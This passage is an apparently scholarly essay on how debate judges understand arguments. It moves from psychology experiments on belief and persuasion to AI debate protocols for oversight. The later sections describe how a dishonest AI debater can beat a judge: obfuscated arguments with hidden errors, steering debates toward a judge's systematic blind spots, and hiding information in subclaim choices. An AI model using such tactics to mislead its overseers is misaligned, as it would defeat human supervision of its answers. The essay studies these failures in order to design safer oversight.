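| Definition | Remembered correctly | Remembered as the opposite | Any other response |
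|---|---|---|---|
| True, no tone | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| True, tone | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False, no tone | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| False, tone | 35% | 33% | 32% |

The errors are mostly of the kind Spinoza's view implies. The students had no general habit of answering "true" when unsure, since they called 8 per cent of the definitions they had never seen false and only 3 per cent true. But while the tone reduced correct answers about false definitions by 20 percentage points, it raised "true" answers by only 12, from 21 to 33 per cent. The other 8 points went to responses that leave the matter open, as Descartes would have expected. The evidence is also limited. Each student met only two false definitions with a tone, so the bottom row rests on at most 70 answers, and the rise in "true" answers falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.067).

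Gilbert and colleagues then tested whether knowing in advance that something is false protects people from believing it. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men and learned, before or after each face appeared, whether the man's happiness was real. Distraction cut correct answers about false smiles from 65 to 35 per cent and left answers about real smiles nearly unchanged. Warning the women beforehand made no detectable difference. But each woman saw only one distracted false smile with a warning and one without, which left 18 answers of each kind after exclusions, too few to rule out a useful benefit. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a judge would be protected by knowing that one debater is lying.

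Their remaining experiment used no tone. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and later judged statements about it. They had speed-read some of these statements about ten seconds earlier, without judging them. Speed-reading a false statement lowered their accuracy on it from 83.1 to 75.5 per cent, so they still rejected about three-quarters of the falsehoods they had speed-read. Students who had already judged a statement were more accurate when they judged it again.

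*You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested whether statements marked as false still affect decisions. People read two crime reports in which true statements were in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Some readers also had to search for digits while they read the false statements. According to the essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, undistracted readers recommended an average prison term of 7.03 years when the false statements were damning and 6.03 years when they were mitigating. Distracted readers recommended 11.15 and 5.83 years, so their average sentence was nearly twice as long when the false statements were damning.

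Gilbert reviewed this and related work in 1991 and concluded that comprehending an idea includes accepting it, and that people believe ideas as automatically as they believe in the objects they see.

### Claims a reader can check

Readers can't check "A twyrin is a doctor" against anything they know, and they learn little from hearing that it is false, because a twyrin could still be almost anything else. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected that this explained the errors people made with such statements. If you hear that it is false that a man owns a television, you can picture him as bookish or poor and remember that. But if you hear that it is false that he drinks tea for breakfast, you can only remember the sentence and the fact that it was false.

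They showed 20 students faces paired with statements of both kinds, marked each statement true or false, and played a tone after some of them. For statements like the one about tea, the tone impaired students' memory that a statement was false more than their memory that one was true, as in 1990. For statements like the one about television, it did not.

A second experiment tested whether readers believe a statement while they are still waiting to hear if it is true. Sixteen students read, for example, that a man thinks things turn out for the best. They then saw a string of letters and had to decide whether it was an English word. People recognise a word faster when it is already on their minds, so students who believed the statement should have been quick to recognise "optimist". They took 626 milliseconds on average when they knew the statement was true, 698 when they did not yet know,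 and 721 when they knew it was false. The time for undecided statements was therefore much closer to the time for false ones than for true ones. The statement had been on the screen for four seconds, so a follower of Spinoza could say that the students had believed it at first, but they would then have stopped within those four seconds, before anyone had given them a reason to.

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You don't have to believe*, used claims that people already had firm views about, such as "Soft soap is edible". Peters (2017) describes the results in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*. Distraction did not lead people to accept the false claims. But people might have accepted the claims at first and consulted their knowledge only when tested, so the researchers varied how long people had to answer. A short deadline hurt performance much less on claims that people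 had read earlier while distracted than on new claims, which suggests that people had checked the earlier claims as they read them.

In another of these experiments, three words appeared one at a time, each for 300 to 600 milliseconds, and together made a true or false claim. People only had to say whether the last word was spelled correctly. They were faster and more accurate when a correctly spelled word completed a true claim or a misspelled word completed a false one. A claim's falsity made it harder for them to confirm a correct spelling, even though the task didn't require them to judge truth and left no time to think about it. Readers who know the subject can evidently reject a claim as quickly and effortlessly as they can accept it.

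Most claims in a debate are meaningful and new to the judge, and they vary in plausibility. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered replication of the Hopi experiment and varied how plausible the statements were. The tendency to remember statements as true disappeared for implausible ones, which people seemed to register as false from the start. An earlier conference report, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (2019), reports that the errors reversed for implausible statements, with true ones more often remembered as false than false ones as true.

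In any experiment that relies on a later memory test, someone who has forgotten whether a statement was true may guess from how plausible it sounds, and the guess doesn't show what they believed when they first read it. Ford and Nadarevic (2025) therefore analyse memory and guessing as separate processes in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*. The possibility of guessing weakens the 1990 results as evidence for Spinoza as much as it weakens the 2022 result as evidence against him. Bongiorno (2021) also notes in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* that other researchers have run experiments much like the original ones and got very different results.

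### Mandelbaum's defence

In *Thinking is Believing* (2014), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends a stronger version of Spinoza's view than most psychologists would. He holds that the human mind is built so that nobody can entertain a thought without immediately believing it. On his account, believing is passive, like a reflex, while rejecting takes effort. One objection is that people can entertain claims they don't seem to believe. Mandelbaum replies that people often work out what they believe by observing their own behaviour, and that introspection is a poor guide to the rest. By beliefs he means states that drive inference and action, whether or not the person would endorse them. He accepts that people therefore hold many contradictory beliefs.

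He thinks the students in Hasson and colleagues' study remembered "does not own a television" better because it is surprising and easy to picture, so they thought about it for longer. He adds that people cannot know whether a claim's falsity would be informative until they have considered the claim. If they can consider it without believing it, they can do this with any claim, and it is then unclear why they would end up accepting claims whose falsity would be uninformative.

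Neither reply is fully convincing. The suggestion about memory cannot explain the reaction times to "optimist", because that experiment did not test memory. The mystery may arise because people consider every claim neutrally but forget more often that the dull ones were false. The test that Hasson and colleagues used allowed only "true" or "false" as answers, so a person who remembered the words about tea but not their label had to pick one.

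A 1985 experiment by Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff gives Mandelbaum better evidence. It built on earlier studies in which people tried to pick out the real suicide note in each of 25 pairs and received invented scores, such as 24 or 7 correct. After the experimenters admitted that the scores were fictitious, people who had received high ones still thought they were good at the task. Wegner and colleagues told people beforehand that the scores would be fictitious, and people's estimates of their own performance still followed the scores. Mandelbaum argues that if believing what one reads were only a useful habit, people should have been able to drop it once they knew that it did not apply.

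Peters answers that they may have forgotten to apply the warning or been too hurried to do so. The experimenters' question also matters, because it asked for an estimate and these people had no information about how well they had done except the fictitious score. A debate judge who discovers that one of Alice's figures is invented, however, can still use the table to reach a judgment.

Peters' main objection is that nearly all the evidence comes from people under strain. Readers may stay neutral until distraction prevents them from checking a claim, and only then accept it by default. Experiments on distracted people cannot rule this out. If so, an unhurried judge would not start by believing each debater. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* (Mayo, 2024) reviews evidence that people also reject information spontaneously, without the second, effortful stage that Spinoza's followers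 describe.

### Brief acceptance and lasting persuasion

The claim that people believe, at least briefly, everything they understand has not held up well. There is better evidence that people who are distracted while reading an unfamiliar but plausible claim, and who know nothing they could check it against, tend to remember it as true even if someone has told them it is false. Debaters would have good reason to make false claims of this sort. For example, Alice's charge that South graded its own patients is plausible, the judge has no prior knowledge of the matter, and finding the footnote takes some attention.

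Even so, a belief that lasts only until the judge checks it is different from one the judge still holds when voting. In the Hopi experiment, the tone sounded within a second of the word "false" and the person could not go back, whereas a judge with a written transcript can reread it. If Martin believed Alice for half a second before he looked at the footnote, that did not affect his verdict. Mandelbaum's own theory allows for such a judge, since he distinguishes the beliefs people acquire automatically from the claims they consciously endorse, and voting is a form of endorsement.

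Automatic acceptance alone also cannot explain why a judge favours one side. If Ruth accepts Alice's charge on understanding it, she must also accept Bob's denial on understanding it. She then holds two contradictory beliefs, and something else must determine which she gives up. This may be the footnote, the greater plausibility of one story, or Alice having spoken last, when Ruth had no time left. The experiments on single statements do not test this choice, because the experimenter always supplied the right answer and participants had no reason to doubt it. Ruth has only Bob's claim that Alice is wrong, and she has to assess that claim too.

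Repetition is more likely to have lasting effects. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, review research showing that people rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, even if the statement is "The Earth is a perfect square". A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that people believe the statement, but it gives a debater a reason to repeat a claim in every turn. Porot and Mandelbaum also describe a mechanism for rejecting claims, which checks whether a claim is plausible and its source reliable. They say people mostly use it when they expect an attack on something they believe. A judge with no stake in the safety of two hospitals may therefore be less alert than one with an opinion to defend, even though we usually want judges to be neutral.

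### Following an argument and yielding to it

Arguments take longer to follow than the sentence about the twyrin, and many people never follow them at all. The social psychologist William McGuire built this into a model of persuasion in the 1960s. To influence someone, a message must first get through, which requires the person to attend to it and understand it. McGuire called this reception. The person must then yield, meaning accept what they have understood. The probability of influence is the product of the two:

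$$P(\text{influence}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{yielding} \mid \text{reception})$$

A more able person is more likely to understand a message but also more likely to see what is wrong with it. Suppose Alice makes a misleading argument to three judges. The least able judge has a 20 per cent chance of following it and, having followed it, a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. Multiplying these gives an 18 per cent chance that the argument persuades this judge. For the middle judge, both chances are 60 per cent, which gives 36 per cent. The most able judge has a 90 per cent chance of following the argument but only a 20 per cent chance of then accepting it, which again gives 18 per cent. The middle judge is twice as likely to be misled as either of the others, because this judge understands enough to be convinced by the argument but not enough to see its flaw.

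A harder argument can change which judge is most likely to be influenced. If the three judges' chances of following the argument fall to 2, 15 and 70 per cent, and their chances of yielding stay the same, the probabilities of influence become 1.8, 9 and 14 per cent. The ablest judge is now the most likely to be influenced, because the others mostly fail to understand Alice's argument. No single level of ability is therefore the most vulnerable to every argument, and a judge who performs well in easy debates may be among the most vulnerable when the debaters improve.

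Alice Eagly and Rebecca Warren tested the idea in *Intelligence, Comprehension, and Opinion Change* (1976) by presenting messages with and without supporting arguments. People who scored higher on verbal intelligence were harder to persuade with a bare assertion, which takes little effort to understand. When the message included arguments that a reader had to follow, they were easier to persuade than people with lower scores because they understood the arguments better. This fits the model, because the effect of verbal intelligence on persuasion depended on how much there was to understand.

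Other evidence supports McGuire only in part. Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood combined the results of many experiments in *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992). They found that people with moderate self-esteem were the most easily influenced, as McGuire predicted, since he expected self-esteem, like intelligence, to help reception and hinder yielding. For intelligence, people with lower scores were more easily influenced than those with higher ones. McGuire's model implies this result if nearly everyone in the experiments could understand the messages, so that only differences in yielding mattered. But the same result would appear if intelligence simply made people harder to persuade, in which case the model adds nothing. Eagly and Warren's result gives some reason to prefer the first explanation, but it comes from a single experiment.

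Typical persuasion experiments provide the least evidence about messages that most people find hard, which are the kind that matter for debate. They also measure whether people's views moved towards the message, not whether they should have. An able reader who changes their mind because of a good argument counts as influenced, just like a weak reader who falls for a bad one.

Joan's case shows another limit of the model. She lost track of Alice's argument but was persuaded anyway, by Alice's assurance and by hearing her last. The model can cover this case if Joan received and yielded to the conclusion alone, but that doesn't require understanding the argument. Later theories of persuasion, such as Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's, treat this as a separate route, in which people who cannot or will not examine the arguments rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. The weakest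 judge in the example above is therefore easier to persuade than the arithmetic suggests.

McGuire's model also has only one speaker, whereas a debate judge must follow the reply as well. Suppose Bob does get another turn and cites the footnote, but explaining why it refutes the charge takes more steps than making the charge did. Suppose also that the three judges, from weakest to strongest, have a 30, 80 and 95 per cent chance of following Alice, and that those who follow her have a 10, 30 and 90 per cent chance of following Bob. The chance of understanding the charge but not the answer is then 27 per cent for the weakest judge, 56 per cent for the middle one and about 10 per cent for the strongest. The middle judge again does worst, this time without any assumption about how readily each judge yields. Hearing an opponent therefore protects a judge only if the refutation is about as easy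 to follow as the error.

### Telling people to disregard what they know

Courts regularly ask jurors to disregard evidence they have heard and understood, as a debate judge must disregard a refuted claim. For example, a witness may mention a confession that the judge then rules inadmissible, and the jurors must reach a verdict as if they had never heard it. Experimenters study this with mock jurors, who read or watch one of several versions of a trial. One group never learns of the disputed evidence, a second learns of it and may use it, and a third learns of it but is told to disregard it. If the instruction works perfectly, the third group should convict as often as the first.

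Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies, with 8,474 participants, in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006). Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible. When a lawyer objected to evidence and the judge allowed it, the dispute seemed to draw attention to the evidence and increase its influence.

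Jurors who use evidence they were told to disregard may be unwilling, rather than unable, to put it out of their minds. A confession that the police recorded illegally is still evidence of guilt, so a juror who wants to convict the guilty has a reason to use it whatever the judge says. Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers separated the two explanations in *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (1997). Their mock jurors heard about a recording that incriminated the defendant. They largely disregarded it when the judge excluded it because it was hard to make out, but it still influenced them when the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally. The jurors had understood the recording equally well in both cases, so understanding it cannot explain why they failed to set it aside in the second.

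A debate judge who rejects a claim is usually in the same position as the jurors who heard that the recording was unreliable. Martin does not want to use the charge of misgrading once he knows it is false. The more discouraging results, on reliable but forbidden evidence, apply when the rules of a debate tell judges to ignore something they have good reason to believe, such as a true point that the debater did not support properly.

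Mock jurors can trust a trial judge's ruling that evidence is unreliable because the judge has authority. In a debate, the charge of unreliability comes from an opponent who wants to win, so the debate judge has to decide whether it is fair before disregarding the claim. The mock-jury studies can therefore show whether a judge who has recognized a claim as unreliable is still influenced by it, but not how often judges recognize unreliable claims.

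A refutation also may not undo all the effects of the claim it refutes. Someone who hears that they scored 24 out of 25 on the suicide notes may start to think of reasons for the score, such as having a friend who was once depressed, and these reasons remain when the score is withdrawn. Similarly, while Ruth believed that South had misgraded its patients, she might have begun to doubt South's other figures. If Bob then refuted the charge, she would have to remember which of her doubts had come from it.

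### Stating a case one rejects

These experiments measure what people believe or decide, mostly without testing whether they understood the material. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to measure understanding separately, which he called the ideological Turing test. He named it after Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. In the ideological version, a person tries to pass for a supporter of a view they reject. For example, a socialist writes the case for free markets and passes if readers cannot tell it from cases written by real supporters.

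Charlotte Brand, Daniel Brady and Tom Stafford have since turned Caplan's proposal into an experimental measure of open-mindedness and perspective-taking. People write arguments for a position they oppose, and supporters of that position judge the arguments. A writer who passes has shown some understanding of a case without accepting it, so the design suits the question of whether comprehension requires agreement. It also avoids relying on people's own reports of how well they understand their opponents, which are likely to overstate it.

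Passing the test still doesn't show that someone has the comprehension a judge needs. A mimic can pick up the other side's vocabulary and favourite examples without knowing how the steps of its argument support the conclusion, and supporters who read quickly may not notice. The test also doesn't measure whether someone knows what would refute the view, which its sincere supporters may not know themselves. Someone who understands a position perfectly can also fail by writing poorly or by stating it more carefully than most of its supporters do. In a debate, judges could write out each side's case, and the debaters, who know what they were arguing, could then mark the result for missing steps.

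The timing of such a test matters, because belief can affect comprehension as well as the other way round. Abendroth and Richter (2021) showed each of 54 students one of two videos about a scientific controversy over spider silk. The videos contained the same facts but argued for opposite conclusions. The students then read two texts, one on each side, and better understood the text that agreed with their video. How plausible they found each text fully accounted for the difference. A judge who comes to believe the opening speaker may therefore follow the opponent less well, and so might do badly at restating the opponent's case.

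This makes a low comprehension score hard to interpret if the experimenter tests judges only after the verdict. A judge may have voted against Bob because they never understood him, or may have understood him poorly because they had already sided with Alice. Testing comprehension and recording belief after each speech would help distinguish these explanations. It would also distinguish Joan from Ruth, who voted the same way, but not Ruth from Martin, since both could write out Alice's case well enough to satisfy Alice.

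## How much of an argument a debate judge has to understand

No judge could restate a debater's argument if it had a million steps. Theorists of debate argue that the judge could still give the right verdict, because two capable opponents can narrow their disagreement about the whole argument to one small claim.

### Adding a list by checking one sum

Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debate is about the sum of 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8 and 6. The right answer is 64, but Alice says 67. She must split the list in half and give a total for each half, and she says the first four numbers make 33 and the last four make 34. The judge checks that 33 and 34 make 67. Bob, who can add the whole list, disputes the 34. Alice splits those four numbers, saying that 14 and 3 make 17 and that 8 and 6 make 17, and the judge checks that 17 and 17 make 34. Bob disputes the sum of 8 and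 6. The judge adds them and gets 14, so Alice loses.

The judge has done three additions, while adding the whole list would take seven. Doubling the list adds only one round, so 1,024 numbers take ten additions instead of 1,023, and about a million numbers take 20.

The judge never checked that the first four numbers come to 33, or that 14 and 3 make 17. These unchecked sums matter only when Alice wins, since one false step is enough to make her lose. If she had said 64, with subtotals of 33 and 31, Bob could only have disputed something true. He might have disputed the 31 and then the sum of 8 and 6, which the judge would have found to be 14, as Alice said. The judge would then have accepted 64 without checking the 33. The reason for trusting the 33 would be that Bob wanted to win and would have disputed it if it had been false.

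That reason depends on equilibrium play, in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy. If Bob can always find a false subtotal, Alice always loses with a false answer and wins with a true one, so she does best to give the true answer. Without the rule about splitting, a judge who just voted for the likelier total would give her no reason to show her working. A verdict against her shows only that she made a false claim on the way to 67, and two errors can cancel out and leave a correct total. The judge can conclude that 67 is wrong only because a debater who knew the right total would have no reason to misstate its parts.

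### From lists to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate can in principle settle a very large class of questions. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater can propose a solution, the judge can also settle the questions in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, like those of a sudoku. Further turns extend the range, because a reply can expose what is wrong with a solution. If the number of turns can grow polynomially, the debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

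The proof is short, because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE question has an equivalent in a particular form. Is there a first move for Alice such that, whatever Bob replies, there is a second move for Alice, and so on, after which a quick check gives "yes"? In symbols,

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

where $q$ is the question, the $x$'s are the debaters' moves and $H$ is the judge's check. This is also the condition for Alice to have a winning strategy when she defends "yes". Whoever defends the right answer can therefore force a win.

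One of their examples is counting primes. Counting the primes below $2^{100}$ by testing each number would take about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ tests. In a debate, Alice gives the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. Bob says which half's count is wrong, and they continue with that half. After 100 halvings a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

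The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge never errs in the final check, and that the debaters can state every claim exactly in a message of manageable length. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to answer everything in PSPACE. They take it as a reason to hope that the debaters' ability, rather than the judge's, will limit what debate can supervise.

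### How little of the transcript the judge must read

A debate with polynomially many turns could still be far too long for a person to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, therefore ask how many bits a judge has to inspect, counting both the question and the transcript, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. They call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity, or DQC. For a yes-or-no question $f$ about an input of $n$ bits, their main theorem is

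$$\mathsf{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : DQC(f) \le O(\log n)\}$$

Debate can efficiently settle exactly the questions in the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint added for each input length. For all of these questions, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

Alice writes out the result of every elementary step in a computation. Bob either accepts every result or gives the address of one step that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the address, Alice's result at that step and the two inputs. For a computation with $s$ steps, this comes to $\log_2 s + 3$ bits. With about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long.

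If the answer depends on every bit of an $n$-bit input, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. This is because a judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each place based on the bits already read, has at most $2^\ell$ places to choose from. Letting the judge pick places at random lowers this minimum by at most three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is a little optimistic, because 20 is the minimum. Their own construction needs 63 if the computation takes $n^3$ steps, though that is still very little to read.

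These numbers measure how much the judge reads, not how hard the material is to understand. An elementary step of a computation has two inputs and a rule that everyone knows. In a debate about hospitals, the judge has to interpret each sentence, and its meaning may depend on what the debaters said earlier.

### Understanding the rules instead of the case

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to some software and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function's steps to show that the value is right. The reviewer replies that one step relies on a library that doesn't work as the writer says, and the writer quotes the library's documentation. The reviewer then says the documentation is for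 a different version from the one in use. A person can look up the version in a minute and decide who is right without having read the code.

Unlike Martin, who understood a case without accepting it, this judge accepts a conclusion without understanding the case for it. The judge has to understand the disputed point about the library and the rules that made it decisive. Those rules justify the verdict only if each narrower claim bears on the one before it, and the opponent was free to attack any part of the case, able to find a flaw, and certain to gain by exposing it.

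Such rules could have helped Joan, who lost track of the hospital debate when the percentages came up. If Bob had been able to narrow the dispute to who graded South's patients, Joan could have settled it by reading the footnote.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debate rules that they developed at OpenAI in 2019 with human debaters. In each round, both sides support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. In their example, the dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to whether there are five primes up to 10, and then whether there are two between 5 and 10. The judge only has to see that 7 is the single prime in that range. Under the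 rules, the judge also assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so any claim both sides accept counts as true.

Narrowing a dispute can remove the context that gives a claim its meaning. One of the team's physics questions was about an iceberg floating in a tub with an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the side. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase would make the water spill if the term meant the ice and the air together, but then there is no increase. The debater could use whichever meaning made the challenged part of the argument true, and a judge looking at that part alone would find nothing wrong.

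The team's remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from when it made the claim, before it knew which part would be attacked. If the copy gives a definite meaning, the honest debater attacks the part that this meaning makes false. If different copies give different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In the idealised theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. Experiments with people can only approximate cross-examination, since nobody can copy a human debater.

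### Errors that nobody can find

The theory so far requires Bob to find the false step. At the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that he often couldn't, because a dishonest debater could frequently construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F, against Bob. She picks another claim, A, that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Together these imply F, so one of them must be false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can defend each of the two assertions in the same way, using a new claim that nobody can settle. After ten rounds of splitting, the full argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater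 knows which.

Even if Bob is certain that F is false, he has to guess in every round which half to dispute. His chance of guessing right ten times is 1 in 1,024. If he guesses wrong even once, the judge examines a true step, correctly accepts it, and awards the win to Alice.

The judge can't easily tell this argument from an honest one with 1,024 true steps. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have no false steps or exactly one. If a randomly chosen step is true, the probability that the whole argument is sound rises from 50 per cent to 50.02. To reach 90 per cent, the judge would have to check 911 steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can do that much checking doesn't need an elaborate debate, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments and have them checked.

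They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. To know which half to dispute, Bob would have to know roughly where the factors lie, and if he could do that repeatedly, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type. They were more worried by their physics questions, because they could apparently build obfuscated arguments for all of them that looked like honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 claims and another had more than 20 before they were half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure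 of a claim to favour the honest side.

Beth Barnes had already run into this problem in 2019, when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets must travel equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, suggested that one jet would go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Her doubt may have been reasonable, but a debater who can't identify the faulty step loses under rules that settle a debate on one disputed step.

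Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a class called MA, where a debater can write out a full proof and a quick check, which may use random choices, can verify it. This removes most of the benefit expected from the PSPACE result. It also means that the judge needs to understand more than the rules. If Bob finds no error in Alice's argument, that is evidence for her only if he would probably have found an error had there been one. That depends on how hard her argument is for a system like Bob, which the judge is badly placed to know.

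### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward if an answer drawn at random with that probability matches hers.
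2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the question into subclaims that together would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for the first subclaim, and a trusted random process draws "true" or "false" with that probability. He does the same for each subclaim in turn, taking account of the answers already drawn.
4. The drawn answers settle the question one way or the other. If Bob's estimates for the parts make "yes" more likely than his estimate for the whole did, Alice gains on average by having said "too low". The size of her gain depends on the size of the inconsistency, and Bob loses the same amount.
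5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they debate it in the same way. The possible reward grows at least fourfold each round.
6. In the last round, a human answer to one small question takes the place of the drawn answers, and Alice gains if she has correctly said in which direction Bob's estimate was wrong.

Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one to debate further, and Bob's estimate for it is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides an error among ten subclaims again in the next round, his estimate will be wrong by at most 1 point. Her reward is small because she can't show that his doubts are misplaced. Under these rules, unlike the older ones, an argument that neither debater understands doesn't count in Alice's favour.

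Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using computing power comparable to hers. But "comparable" allows for a large factor. The computation Bob needs grows with $2^{2q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in a round, and for ten subclaims this is already more than a million. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires access to the true answers. It therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will produce him. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with this protocol on long reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. They describe their experiment as a study of misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

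An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts change the probability of its conclusion by even less. More exactly, if every part's probability changes by less than $\epsilon$, the conclusion's must change by less than $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is less than 1. An argument that needs all of eleven subclaims to be true isn't stable, because if Bob lowers the probability of each from 100 to 95 per cent, the conclusion's falls to 57 per cent. If the argument instead needs only a majority of eleven independent pieces of evidence, the same change lowers the conclusion's probability by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

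A dishonest Bob can defeat a true but unstable argument by doubting every part slightly, because no single estimate is then wrong enough for Alice to gain much from it. Without stability, the protocol therefore remains safe but becomes less useful, since it may reject a long, correct proof in which every step is essential.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making such arguments stable by supporting each step with several pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. But this is safe only if the pieces are independent. If ten studies all rely on one faulty instrument, the majority could support a false conclusion. The protocol can't test for independence, so somebody has to judge whether the pieces are independent, which may require understanding much of the case.

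The guarantee also applies to training as a whole, not to each verdict. If the conditions hold and training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, Alice's answers are correct with probability greater than $1-4\epsilon$, which is 96 per cent when $\epsilon$ is 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to later work how to prevent debaters from hiding information in their choice of subclaims and how to deal with human judges who are systematically wrong.

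### When the judge is wrong about the last claim

All these protocols end with a human answering a small question. The theory treats the human as an oracle, a source that answers questions without anyone examining how. Geoffrey Irving has worked out what happens if the oracle is sometimes wrong and gives each possible answer with some probability.

Suppose a judge is asked several times whether 8 and 6 make 14, and each answer is independent of the others. If the judge makes random errors and says "yes" seven times in ten, the majority of 11 answers is right 92 per cent of the time, and taking more answers raises that further. If the judge has a misconception and says "yes" only three times in ten, the error is systematic, and the majority of 11 answers is wrong 92 per cent of the time. Repetition makes the judge more consistent, but it improves accuracy only if each answer is more likely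 to be right than wrong.

Systematic errors are especially harmful in a debate because the debaters influence which question the judge has to answer. A judge may get 99 sums in 100 right but always think that 8 and 6 make 17. Alice can then claim that the list of eight numbers comes to 67, put her whole error into that one sum, and win even though Bob finds the error. People do make systematic errors. Liu and colleagues point out that even trained judges show anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls later estimates towards it, as well as hindsight bias and mistakes in statistical reasoning.

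In a better protocol, Alice would reach the answer without relying on the bad question. She could pair 8 with 3 and 14 with 6, for example, and still get 31 for the second half of the list. Irving suggests encouraging this by letting Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions, using a rule he fixes in advance. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would still work if the judge got any such fraction of the questions wrong.

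It is difficult to say which set of questions the judge's error rate should be measured over. A judge who is wrong about 1 per cent of everyday questions may be wrong about most of the questions that trained debaters lead to. If the 1 per cent refers to all the questions anyone might ask, it could include every question relevant to a particular case, and Bob could then overrule the judge on all of them, even where the judge was right.

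In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, the cognitive scientist Voudouris argues that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but if the jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Voudouris and others argue for juries on theoretical grounds and call urgently for solutions to judge hacking.

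How much a jury helps depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses a standard formula for this. If $K$ jurors each err with probability $\epsilon$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\bar\rho$, the variance of the jury's averaged error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\bigr]$$

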